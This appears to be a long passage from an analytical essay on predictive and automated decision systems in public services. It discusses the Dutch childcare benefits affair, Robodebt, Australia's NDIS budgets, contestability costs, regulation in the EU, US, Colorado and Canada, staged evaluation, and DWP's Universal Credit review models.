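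Loomis could therefore look for factual errors but could not learn how much each fact had counted. In practice, even the facts may be hard to correct. Wang and colleagues cite research that found that wrong criminal records had led to wrong COMPAS scores, and that defendants couldn't change or challenge the data the tool used.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

From 2013, the Dutch tax administration used a model trained on past cases to score childcare benefit applications for risk of error or fraud. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that not having Dutch nationality raised the score. Officials checked the applications with the highest scores, but the system didn't show them why a score was high.

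Officials used the model to choose whom to check, but they themselves decided who had committed fraud and calculated what parents owed. They also stopped payments to whole groups of parents who used childminding agencies under suspicion. They read the law as requiring parents to repay a full year's benefit for small faults, such as being unable to prove they had paid all of their own share of the costs. Some families owed tens of thousands of euros.

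In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, which led the government to resign in January 2021, officials wrongly accused about 30,000 parents of fraud. Parents often couldn't find out what they had supposedly done wrong. Officials didn't always say which document was missing, and some parents who asked for their files received pages of blacked-out text. Wang and colleagues rightly treat this as a failure of contestability, but explaining the scores would not have been enough. Until October 2019, the country's highest administrative court accepted officials' harsh reading of the law, so even a parent with a complete file could lose.

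### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated welfare debts without making predictions. From 2016, the welfare agency's computers compared people's annual income in tax records with the income they had reported every two weeks while on benefits. If the figures differed and the person didn't supply payslips or other evidence, the system spread the annual income evenly over the year and calculated a debt.

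Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses the job and correctly reports no income for the next 13 while on benefits. The annual income is A$26,000, so averaging gives

26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight

The person now appears to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits. Anyone with irregular work could get a false debt this way, even though every figure in the records was right.

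Such a debt, unlike a prediction, can be disproved, and people with old payslips did so. But the agency required people to prove that they owed nothing, sometimes years later. Tribunal members also rejected debts based on averaging, but the government neither appealed nor stopped using the method. The tribunal didn't publish these rulings, so most other people with similar debts never learned of them. In late 2019, the government conceded in court that averaging was not a lawful basis for a debt. By then, according to the judge who approved a settlement in 2021, it had unlawfully demanded at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million of it. A successful appeal protects other people only if the agency has to correct the same error in their cases.

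### Australia's computed disability budgets

Australia is preparing to calculate budgets for people in its National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. *Securing the NDIS for future generations* (2026), published by the NDIA, the agency that runs the scheme, says the new process will start in April 2027.

Under the plan described in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *NDIS rules* (2026), an assessor interviews the person using a standard tool called I-CAN and a questionnaire about their circumstances, then writes a report. The agency uses a set of calculations to turn the report into a budget, which an official checks and approves. NDIA's *Update on the new way of planning for the NDIS* says that trained staff, not automated systems, will approve plans, but the department's *New framework planning*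 says that staff must follow the budget rules.

That document lists five ways of setting the amounts. For help at home, the budget is the assessed number of hours multiplied by an hourly price. For therapy and community activities, the assessment assigns the person a level of need, and each level corresponds to an amount of money. The other amounts come from quotes or benchmark prices, policy decisions or a single fixed sum. None of these methods predicts what a person will do, so the plan resembles Robodebt more than a risk score, although it starts with an interview.

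Suppose a man needs 25 hours of help a week at A$70 an hour, but the assessor records 20. His budget will be A$18,200 a year too low. The department's *Reviews and appeals under the new way of planning (from mid-2026)* (2026) says he can ask for an internal review and then go to an independent tribunal. Either can consider whether the assessment captured his needs and whether the official applied the rules correctly. Either can also arrange a new assessment, which may raise or lower the result.

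The fact sheet also says that reviews will no longer look at individual supports. If the assessment is accurate but the amount for his level of need doesn't buy enough therapy, a review that checks only whether staff followed the rules will confirm the budget. That is like telling Nadia that 11% is the correct score. Rules can allow for unusual cases only if the people who wrote them foresaw those cases.

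Accounts of the tribunal's powers have conflicted. Guardian Australia reported that managers had told staff the tribunal would be able to send a plan back for another assessment but not change it. According to the department's fact sheet, the tribunal "stands in the shoes of the original decision maker" and has the same powers as the official. Even if it has those powers, the tribunal has to apply the budget rules.

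When the government consulted the public early in 2026, it didn't release its draft rules for the assessment or the budget calculation. People with Disability Australia's submission, *NDIS Rules* (2026), said consultation could not be genuine without full information. The department received 1,518 responses. Its July summary, also titled *NDIS Rules* (2026), acknowledged that people had been able to comment only on how these rules were meant to work. Respondents wanted to see how scores determine funding, and to check the assessment report before anyone set the budget. The government delayed the start to April 2027 and promised a second consultation for August and September.

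The assessment tool is in dispute too. The department says its developers have refined it over 20 years. *I-CANnot. Is the computer algo replacing the clinician up to the task?* (Weisenberger, 2026) reports on a submission to the Senate arguing that nobody has properly validated or independently reviewed it for this purpose. An individual appeal is a poor way to settle this dispute, for the same reason that Nadia can't test a credit agency's percentages.

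Parliament passed a related law in August 2026 that lets the agency automate some administrative tasks, such as processing claims. The department's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) says the agency must publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start. This notice helps people know a computer is involved, but a week leaves little time to object. An independent review in 2029 will examine how the law has affected people's rights to review and appeal.

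### Do appeals use up the savings?

Wang and colleagues argue that giving people a proper way to contest decisions is expensive. A deployer has to give them their data and information about the model, teach them how it works, and pay staff to hear appeals. Since vendors promise savings from removing staff from the process, these costs undercut the reason for buying the model. None of the eight systems they studied seemed to offer an adequate way to contest decisions.

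They give no figures, but a rough calculation shows that the answer depends on how many people appeal and how much each appeal costs. The support programme from the first section has 10,000 applicants and 500 places. Suppose a model saves an hour of staff time per application, worth $40, for a total of $400,000. Sending explanations to the 9,500 people refused, at $2 each, costs $19,000. If 5% of them appeal and each appeal costs $400, appeals cost $190,000, and the programme keeps $191,000 of its savings. The savings disappear if about 10% appeal, or about 2% if each appeal needs a hearing that costs $2,000.

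A simple model can lower these costs. If staff can correct a wrong entry and recalculate the score for $20, and half the appeals are about wrong entries, the bill for appeals falls from $190,000 to about $100,000. Credit scoring in the United States shows that this can work on a large scale. Lenders must tell people the main reasons for a refusal, and credit agencies must investigate disputed entries, yet lenders still find automated scores worthwhile. Wang and colleagues note that credit scores still have serious problems. A simple model also doesn't shorten the conversation in which Nadia explains her leave.

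Another way to save money is to review only some cases. It is better to review anyone who plausibly claims that a fact is wrong or missing, whatever their score, than only people close to the cut-off, because a serious error can push someone far from it. If the lender reviewed only applicants within three points of the 10% cut-off, it would not review Nadia, whose score is 14%, although both of her complaints are valid.

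Wang and colleagues' claim is therefore too strong as a general rule, but it is convincing for decisions that need a long hearing, such as those about detention or a family's children. Their point also applies to savings that look real only because few people appeal. People may not appeal because they accept the decision, or because they don't know about it, are too ill or don't have time. The Australian government expects its standard budgets to cause fewer disputes. That would benefit everyone if it happened because assessments were more accurate, but it would harm the people assessed if it happened because they were allowed to dispute less.

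A larger appeals budget doesn't solve the problem of scarcity. If the support programme has filled all 500 places, someone who wins an appeal gets nothing unless another person loses a place. With 475 appeals and a success rate of one in ten, the programme would need to hold back about 48 places, and could later give any left over to the next people in line. A transplant service can't hold back a donated liver while a patient appeals, so its patients need to be able to check and dispute their scores while they are still waiting. The public calculator proposed for Britain's liver scheme would make this easier.

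## What should a deployer have to show?

An appeal can correct one decision, but it can't show whether a model works for the thousands of people who never appeal. Somebody has to test the whole system, and critics and defenders of prediction disagree about who should. If critics have to prove harm, an agency can keep using a bad model until an outsider gets the data. If the deployer has to prove benefit first, people may go without a useful tool while the deployer collects the evidence.

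### The case for a presumption against prediction

Wang and colleagues put the burden on developers and deployers. They hold that any use of predictive optimisation is "illegitimate by default" until someone justifies it. In outline, they argue:

1. Developers promise that these systems are accurate, fair and efficient, and the public has accepted them on that basis.
2. At a minimum, a legitimate system must do what its developers promise.
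3. Seven flaws stop systems from doing so. The flaws come from steps every developer has to take, such as choosing a target variable, so no technical fix removes them.
4. A new system will therefore probably fall short too.
5. So the people who want to use it should first have to show how it avoids the flaws.

Earlier sections covered all seven flaws. Accurate predictions may lead to poor decisions, the variable being predicted may differ from what it is meant to measure, and the training data may not match the setting where the model is used. Predictions may be inaccurate, errors may affect some groups more than others, people may be unable to contest decisions, and some may game the score.

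To find examples, Wang and colleagues read the New York Times's top 100 search results for "algorithm", a page of results from the global technology news site Rest of World, papers from a machine-learning conference, and descriptions of data-science contests and datasets. They chose eight systems that were in use, widespread, important in people's lives and documented well enough to assess. For each system and flaw, they recorded whether earlier research had shown the flaw in that system itself (concrete evidence) or the evidence was partial or circumstantial.

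| System | What it predicts | What the prediction informs | Flaws with concrete evidence, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Re-arrest or a missed court date | Release and bail | 6 |
| Allegheny County's family screening tool | Foster care or repeated referrals | Child-protection investigations | 6 |
| HireVue | Success in a job | Interviews and hiring | 3 |
| EAB Navigate | Staying enrolled or graduating | Help for students | 2 |
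| Facebook's suicide prediction | High risk of suicide | Welfare checks | 2 |
| Optum ImpactPro | Health spending | Places on extra-care programmes | 2 |
| Upstart | Repayment or future salary | Loans and interest rates | 1 |
| Velogica | Death or a lapsed policy | Life insurance and its price | 0 |

### From eight systems to all of them

The evidence is concrete for 22 of the 56 combinations of system and flaw, and 12 of those 22 concern COMPAS and the Allegheny tool, which researchers have studied far more than the rest. The other systems might look as bad if anyone could examine them, and Wang and colleagues say that a partial mark often reflects a company's secrecy rather than weak evidence. Secrecy is a good reason to demand disclosure from the company behind Velogica, but it isn't evidence that Velogica misprices life insurance.

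Eight is also a small number. Suppose that 30% of all such systems avoid the flaws. The chance that eight systems picked at random would all be flawed is then

0.7⁸ ≈ 0.06

or about 6%, so even a random sample of eight wouldn't firmly rule out that nearly a third of systems are sound. This sample wasn't random either. News stories about algorithms are often about things going wrong, and a system with "sufficient documentation" is often one that somebody has already investigated.

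The general conclusion therefore depends much more on the third step of the argument than on the count. That step is fairly convincing as a list of things to check, because every developer has to pick a target variable and train on past data. But flaws vary in degree. Britain's liver score uses five-year survival as its target variable, which isn't all that patients want from a transplant, but that gap is much smaller than the one between health spending and illness. A table that only marks whether a flaw is present doesn't record this difference.

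Whether a system meets the minimum condition depends on what its developer promised. Suppose one vendor promises to cut needless detention by 40% and achieves 20%, while another promises 5% and achieves 5%. Only the second meets its stated aims, although the first achieves four times the reduction. The condition is a good test of honesty, since a government that broke its promises about a system would have misled the public, but it doesn't show which system is worth having. Wang and colleagues present it only as a necessary condition, and add others that a system might also have to meet, such as public deliberation about its goals. They worry that an agency that buys a model is letting a private company make its policy.

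Their presumption is also milder than "illegitimate" suggests. They accept that some applications may overcome the flaws, and that a system may be legitimate if every alternative, including shutting it down, would cause other serious harm. They want developers to have to justify their systems, so they wrote a rubric of 27 questions, two to five for each flaw, based on the failures they had found. Campaigners and journalists can use it to challenge a system, and developers would have to answer it before deployment. Developers without satisfying answers "should not be permitted to move forward".

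For the rubric to work, somebody must be able to judge the deployer's answers and refuse permission. Any presumption against using a tool must also allow limited trials, because it could never be overturned without evidence of whether the tool improves officials' decisions, and nobody can get that evidence until some officials have used it.

### Existing procedures make mistakes too

An agency that rejects a model goes back to its officials or written rules, and defenders of prediction argue that these deserve the same scrutiny. Johnson and Zhang call the procedure an agency would otherwise use the "bureaucratic counterfactual". In their account, officials writing eligibility rules agree vaguely that help should go to the deserving, pick characteristics that seem relevant, and divide them into categories such as "below the poverty line". Organised groups can get their own category added,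 and few agencies then test whether the rules achieve anything.

A rule of this kind has most of the seven flaws. Income is only a proxy for need, a family just above the line may be worse off than one just below it, people can adjust their working hours to stay under the line, and nobody has shown that those who qualify gain most from the help. If Wang and colleagues had included ordinary eligibility rules in their comparison, they might have found many of the same flaws in them.

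Crude rules aren't the only alternative to a model. Across a range of tasks, a well-designed formula that an official can work out by hand is about as accurate as machine learning. An agency could also test its rules if it chose to, though it could test its model too.

Existing procedures often perform poorly. According to *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (2026), estimates of the error rate in the US Department of Labor's workers' compensation system run from 20% to 40%, and 44% of food stamp refusals are incorrect. Not all of those refusals denied food to someone entitled to it, because American reviewers also count procedural faults such as a defective notice. As of 2017, injured veterans waited five to seven years on average for the result of a disability appeal, and an estimated 7% died waiting. A new model with a record like this would be rejected at once, but the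 existing system stays in use because it was there first.

Caution about models can have downsides too. Oregon withdrew a child-protection tool partly because critics accused a similar one in Allegheny County of racial bias. Rittenhouse and colleagues later found that the Allegheny tool had narrowed racial gaps, though Oregon's tool might still have been a bad one.

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan make the economic case. They use a ratio called the marginal value of public funds:

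value of public funds = benefit to the public ÷ net cost to the government

They put the ratio at infinity for every algorithm they studied because they found no net cost for any of them. Suppose a tool costs $1 million a year, saves the government $3 million and brings the public benefits worth $2 million. Its net cost is negative, and economists by convention call the ratio infinite. A second tool with the same costs and savings, but benefits worth $200 million, also gets an infinite ratio. An infinite ratio means that a tool pays for itself, but it can't be used to rank the tools that do. The ratio also combines everyone's gains and losses, so large savings can hide serious harm to the few people a tool wrongly flags.

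Liu and colleagues explain that the claimed savings depend partly on agencies being able to copy an algorithm cheaply from one place to another. They also warn that a tool's performance varies widely between places, and give the Public Safety Assessment in Cook County as an example. An agency that pays to check the tool locally will save less.

The fairest arrangement is for the deployer to have to prove that a model improves on its current procedure. The defenders are right that a model should face the same standard as the procedure it would replace, but the deployer should supply the evidence. It holds the data, decides when to start, and can run a trial, while an outsider usually struggles to get a single document. A model can also repeat one mistake across a whole country in a day. To prove an improvement, the deployer must measure the errors of its existing procedure, which many agencies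 have never done. The Stanford legal scholars Ho and Martin make a related point about American benefits agencies, where they see a "false choice" between a failing system and reckless automation.

### What the law demands before and during use

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned using AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on their profile or personality traits. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment based on verifiable facts linked to a crime. The Act also bans "social scoring", where an organisation rates people on their behaviour or character and then treats them badly in an unrelated setting or more harshly than their behaviour justifies.

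The Act classes most of the uses in earlier sections as high-risk, including hiring, education, credit scoring, public benefits and assessments of reoffending. Developers of these systems will have to test them, state how accurate they are, look for bias in the data and design them so that people can oversee them. Deployers will have to monitor how the system performs and appoint trained staff with the authority to intervene. Public bodies and some private ones, such as banks that score borrowers, will also have to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a system. They must describe who will be affected, what harm could follow, who will oversee the system and how people can complain.

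None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The amendment described in the previous section postponed them to December 2027 for these uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

In April 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance on "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. Federal agencies must test such a system before using it, write an impact assessment, monitor it, train the staff who use it and offer people a human review where practicable. They had until April 2026 to comply or stop using the system, though an agency's chief AI officer can grant a waiver. The guidance doesn't bind state courts, county child-protection agencies or schools, which make most of the American decisions described in earlier sections.

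Colorado passed a much broader law in 2024. It would have required deployers in fields such as lending, housing and hiring to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and to carry out regular impact assessments. The legislature postponed it to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect, with a narrower law that starts in January 2027. The new law still requires notice, reasons for a refusal, correction of wrong data and human review, but drops the impact assessments.

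Canada's directive on automated decisions has applied to federal departments since 2019. The government last revised it in June 2025 and gave departments with older systems a year to comply. Before using a system, a department must answer a long questionnaire that assigns the system to one of four levels, based on how much it could affect people's rights, health or finances and how long the effects would last. The department must publish the result. At the top two levels, a person must make the final decision.

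| Rules | Accuracy | Target | Fairness | Oversight | Contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (high-risk duties from December 2027) | Developer tests and states it, with no general minimum | Developer records what the data are meant to measure | Developer looks for bias, with no set criterion | Required | Explanation, but no right under the Act to a new decision |
| US federal guidance | Test before use | Agency states the purpose and expected benefit | Agency assesses civil rights, but needn't look for gaps between groups | Required | Human review where practicable |
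| Colorado (from January 2027) | Left out | Left out | Left to discrimination law | Only when someone asks for a review | Reasons, correction and review |
| Canada's directive | Department tests and reports on effectiveness | No specific test | Department tests for bias | Human decision at the top two levels | Explanation and a way to challenge |

The choice of target gets the least attention. The developer of the software that chose patients for extra care by predicted spending could have reported its accuracy truthfully, stated that it predicted spending, and shown that it did so about equally well for Black and white patients. Doctors also had a say in who joined the programme. The software could have met most of the requirements in the table and still passed over sicker Black patients, because the rules don't require anyone to check the predictions against a second measure of what the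 deployer cares about.

They also don't require a deployer to test fairly whether people are better off than under the old procedure. Canada comes closest, since its departments have to publish how effectively a system meets a programme's objectives. But a department can call a system effective because it clears cases faster. American agencies have to state an expected benefit, which is easier than measuring one.

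### Evidence in stages

A deployer can gather the missing evidence in steps, so that few people are exposed to a model before anyone knows much about it.

The safest step is a silent trial, in which the model scores real cases as they arrive but the officials who decide never see the scores. The deployer can check how accurate the model is locally, whether it is well calibrated, whom it would have selected, and how much work it would have created. Liu and colleagues cite a study of Epic's sepsis model, which found that it missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients. A hospital could have discovered both figures in a silent trial, before nurses learned to ignore the alerts.

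A silent trial can still have the selective labels problem if the agency learns outcomes only for the people it selects. The agency can fix this by checking a small random sample of all cases, including those with low scores. A silent trial also can't show how officials would react to the scores or whether anyone would benefit.

Showing what a model adds takes a randomised rollout, in which chance decides which cases or teams get the model first. Many deployers instead compare results before and after introducing it. New Jersey brought in algorithmic risk assessments in 2017, when it largely gave up cash bail, and Liu and colleagues report that detention before trial has since fallen by 67%. They also point out that it is hard to separate the effects of such tools from those of reforming prosecutors and new laws at the same time. If New Jersey had applied the new law in all its courts but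 given the scores to only a randomly chosen half, the difference between the halves would have shown what the scores added.

A good trial has three groups, which use the model, the old procedure and a simple written formula. The third group is needed because a complicated model may beat the old procedure and still do no better than a formula that uses four facts. The deployer should also name the main outcome in advance, so that it can't pick the most flattering one afterwards.

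Once a model is in general use, the deployer needs to regularly publish how many people it selects, how often it is right, how both figures differ between groups, how often officials depart from its predictions, and how many appeals succeed. The legal scholar Daniel Ho argues that such evaluation is part of due process. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court held that how much protection a person is owed depends partly on the risk of a wrong decision and on how much another safeguard would reduce that risk. An agency can't know either of these without measuring its errors.

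Finally, the deployer should decide before it starts what result would make it stop. Without such a rule, an agency that has spent money on a model will be tempted to explain away bad figures. Amsterdam abandoned Smart Check when its pilot went badly, but many agencies have no plan for what to do if a pilot fails.

A stopping rule has to allow for chance. Suppose an agency checks its model every month and stops if the result is bad enough to occur only 5% of the time with a sound model. Over a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is

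1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%

so the agency would scrap nearly half of its good models. Using a limit of about 0.4% for each check brings the yearly risk back to about 5%. The price is that a model that has become slightly worse will take longer to catch, which may be acceptable for tutoring but not for detention. For detention, an agency could accept more false alarms and pause the model while it investigates.

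All this would be excessive for a travel agency's holiday offers. A small charity that ranks 200 applicants has too few people to tell a real effect from chance in a randomised trial, and it may do better with a published formula or a lottery. National agencies handle enough cases to run such a trial, so they should have to.

### Britain's trial on Universal Credit

IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) was testing a model to help choose which Universal Credit claims its staff should review. Universal Credit is the country's main benefit for people of working age. DWP says staff will make all the decisions, but researchers have warned that the model could disadvantage some claimants.

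The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) puts overpayments of Universal Credit at £6.7 billion in 2025–26, or 8.5% of spending on the benefit, down from 9.7% the year before. Most of this was suspected fraud, and the rest was mistakes by claimants and officials.

DWP already looks for wrong payments through Targeted Case Review. DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025) reports that the programme had reviewed more than a million claims by spring 2025. Its target was 5,930 full-time reviewers and £13.6 billion of savings by March 2030. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) found that the reviews had saved an estimated £581 million in three years, more than expected. But only 20% of the claims reviewed in 2024–25 were incorrect, while DWP had expected 24%.

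Four in five people reviewed that year therefore had nothing wrong with their claim. Even when a review changes nothing, it can do far more harm than wasting the reviewer's time, as Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman* (2026) shows. In it, a woman describes repeated reviews of her claim, which went ahead although DWP knew of her history of suicidal thoughts. One account can't show how common such harm is, and nothing suggests that a model picked her for review.

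This also gives DWP a good argument for the model. At a 20% success rate, a million reviews find 200,000 incorrect claims. At 24%, DWP could find the same number with about 833,000 reviews, sparing about 167,000 people a review. Claimants would see that benefit only if DWP did fewer reviews. An agency with a savings target and thousands of reviewers may prefer to keep reviewing a million claims and find 240,000 incorrect ones.

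For each of the five tests, the table lists the relevant information DWP has disclosed and what a claimant or MP would still need to know.

| Test | What is public | What DWP has yet to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The success rate of existing reviews | The model's success rate on comparable claims |
| Target | Reviews look for overpayment, underpayment and fraud | Which of these the model learned to predict |
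| Fairness | Findings about an earlier model | Selection and success rates by group for this one |
| Oversight | Staff make the decisions | What reviewers see, and how often they disagree |
| Contest | Claimants can challenge a change to their benefit | Whether people learn that a model selected them |

The model's target matters a great deal here. The Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains that a review may find that someone is getting too much or too little. The National Audit Office cites DWP's estimate that claimants across all benefits missed out on £3.7 billion in 2025–26 because of their own errors, such as not reporting a change that would have raised their payments. A model trained to find the largest overpayments would direct reviewers away from these people.

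A deployer still needs evidence when a human makes the final decision, because the review is itself the burden the model allocates. In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation each year, how many referrals had proved right, and how the rates differed by characteristics such as age and race. In UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), DWP replied that it doesn't use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and gave none of the rates. The reply may be accurate, since a case review isn't formally a fraud investigation. But a review can uncover suspected fraud, and DWP didn't tell MPs who gets reviewed.

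DWP's earlier model shows why those rates are worth having. It flags risky requests for Universal Credit advances, loans to people waiting for their first payment, and an official checks each one. Government Transformation's *DWP turns to tech to tackle benefit fraud* says the model was reportedly three times as effective as manual sampling at finding high-risk requests. In a letter to MPs, DWP said the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, through about 7,000 requests that officials rejected, or at most about £700 per rejection. According to DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the department paid out 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion in 2024–25 alone. The model could therefore be much better than manual sampling and still make little difference to public spending, though DWP believes its wider controls on advances have prevented far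 more fraud.

Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports that the fairness assessment found the model was more likely to refer claimants aged 35 and over, even though those referrals were less likely to be correct. A higher rate of wrongdoing therefore can't explain why older claimants were referred more often, and DWP conceded that the model was "not working as effectively as we would expect". Age was the only protected characteristic DWP could measure fully. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that an earlier internal analysis, which campaigners obtained under freedom of information law, had also found disparities by disability, marital status and nationality.

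DWP has offered private reassurance about nationality. The IMA (2026), the watchdog for EU citizens' rights in the UK, examined classified material and accepted that nationality is not a risk factor in the advances model. But Amsterdam's model didn't use nationality either, and at first it still wrongly flagged people from migrant backgrounds more often. We can't tell whether the same is happening in Britain without the referral and error rates.

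DWP's reason for secrecy is that fraudsters could exploit what it publishes, which a minister gave as the reason for withholding the results of earlier trials in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit*. This is a good reason to hide the cut-off and the facts that raise a score, but not to hide how often the model is right or how often it selects disabled people, since neither figure would help anyone cheat. DWP has since shown this by publishing a fairness assessment of the advances model and, in July 2026, sending MPs an assessment of that model's effectiveness.

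DWP is in an unusually good position to produce evidence for its new model because it examines a statistical sample of Universal Credit claims every year to estimate fraud and error. It could score those claims with the model, without acting on the scores, and compare the results with what its examiners found. This would require no extra reviews. The sample would also include the kinds of claim that existing reviews rarely cover.

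A randomised comparison would not need to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 20% to 24%, DWP would need about 1,700 claims chosen by the model and 1,700 by the existing method. To check fairness by detecting the same rise within a group that makes up 5% of claimants, it would need about 34,000 of each, unless it deliberately included more people from that group. The programme has reviewed over a million claims, so it could run either comparison.

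DWP should also compare the model with simpler fixes. It estimates that it overpaid £62 million in 2025–26 because it failed to take account of income from other benefits, although the National Audit Office points out that DWP's own records show which benefits people receive. DWP could prevent these overpayments by connecting its records, without making predictions about claimants or asking them to prove that their claims are honest.
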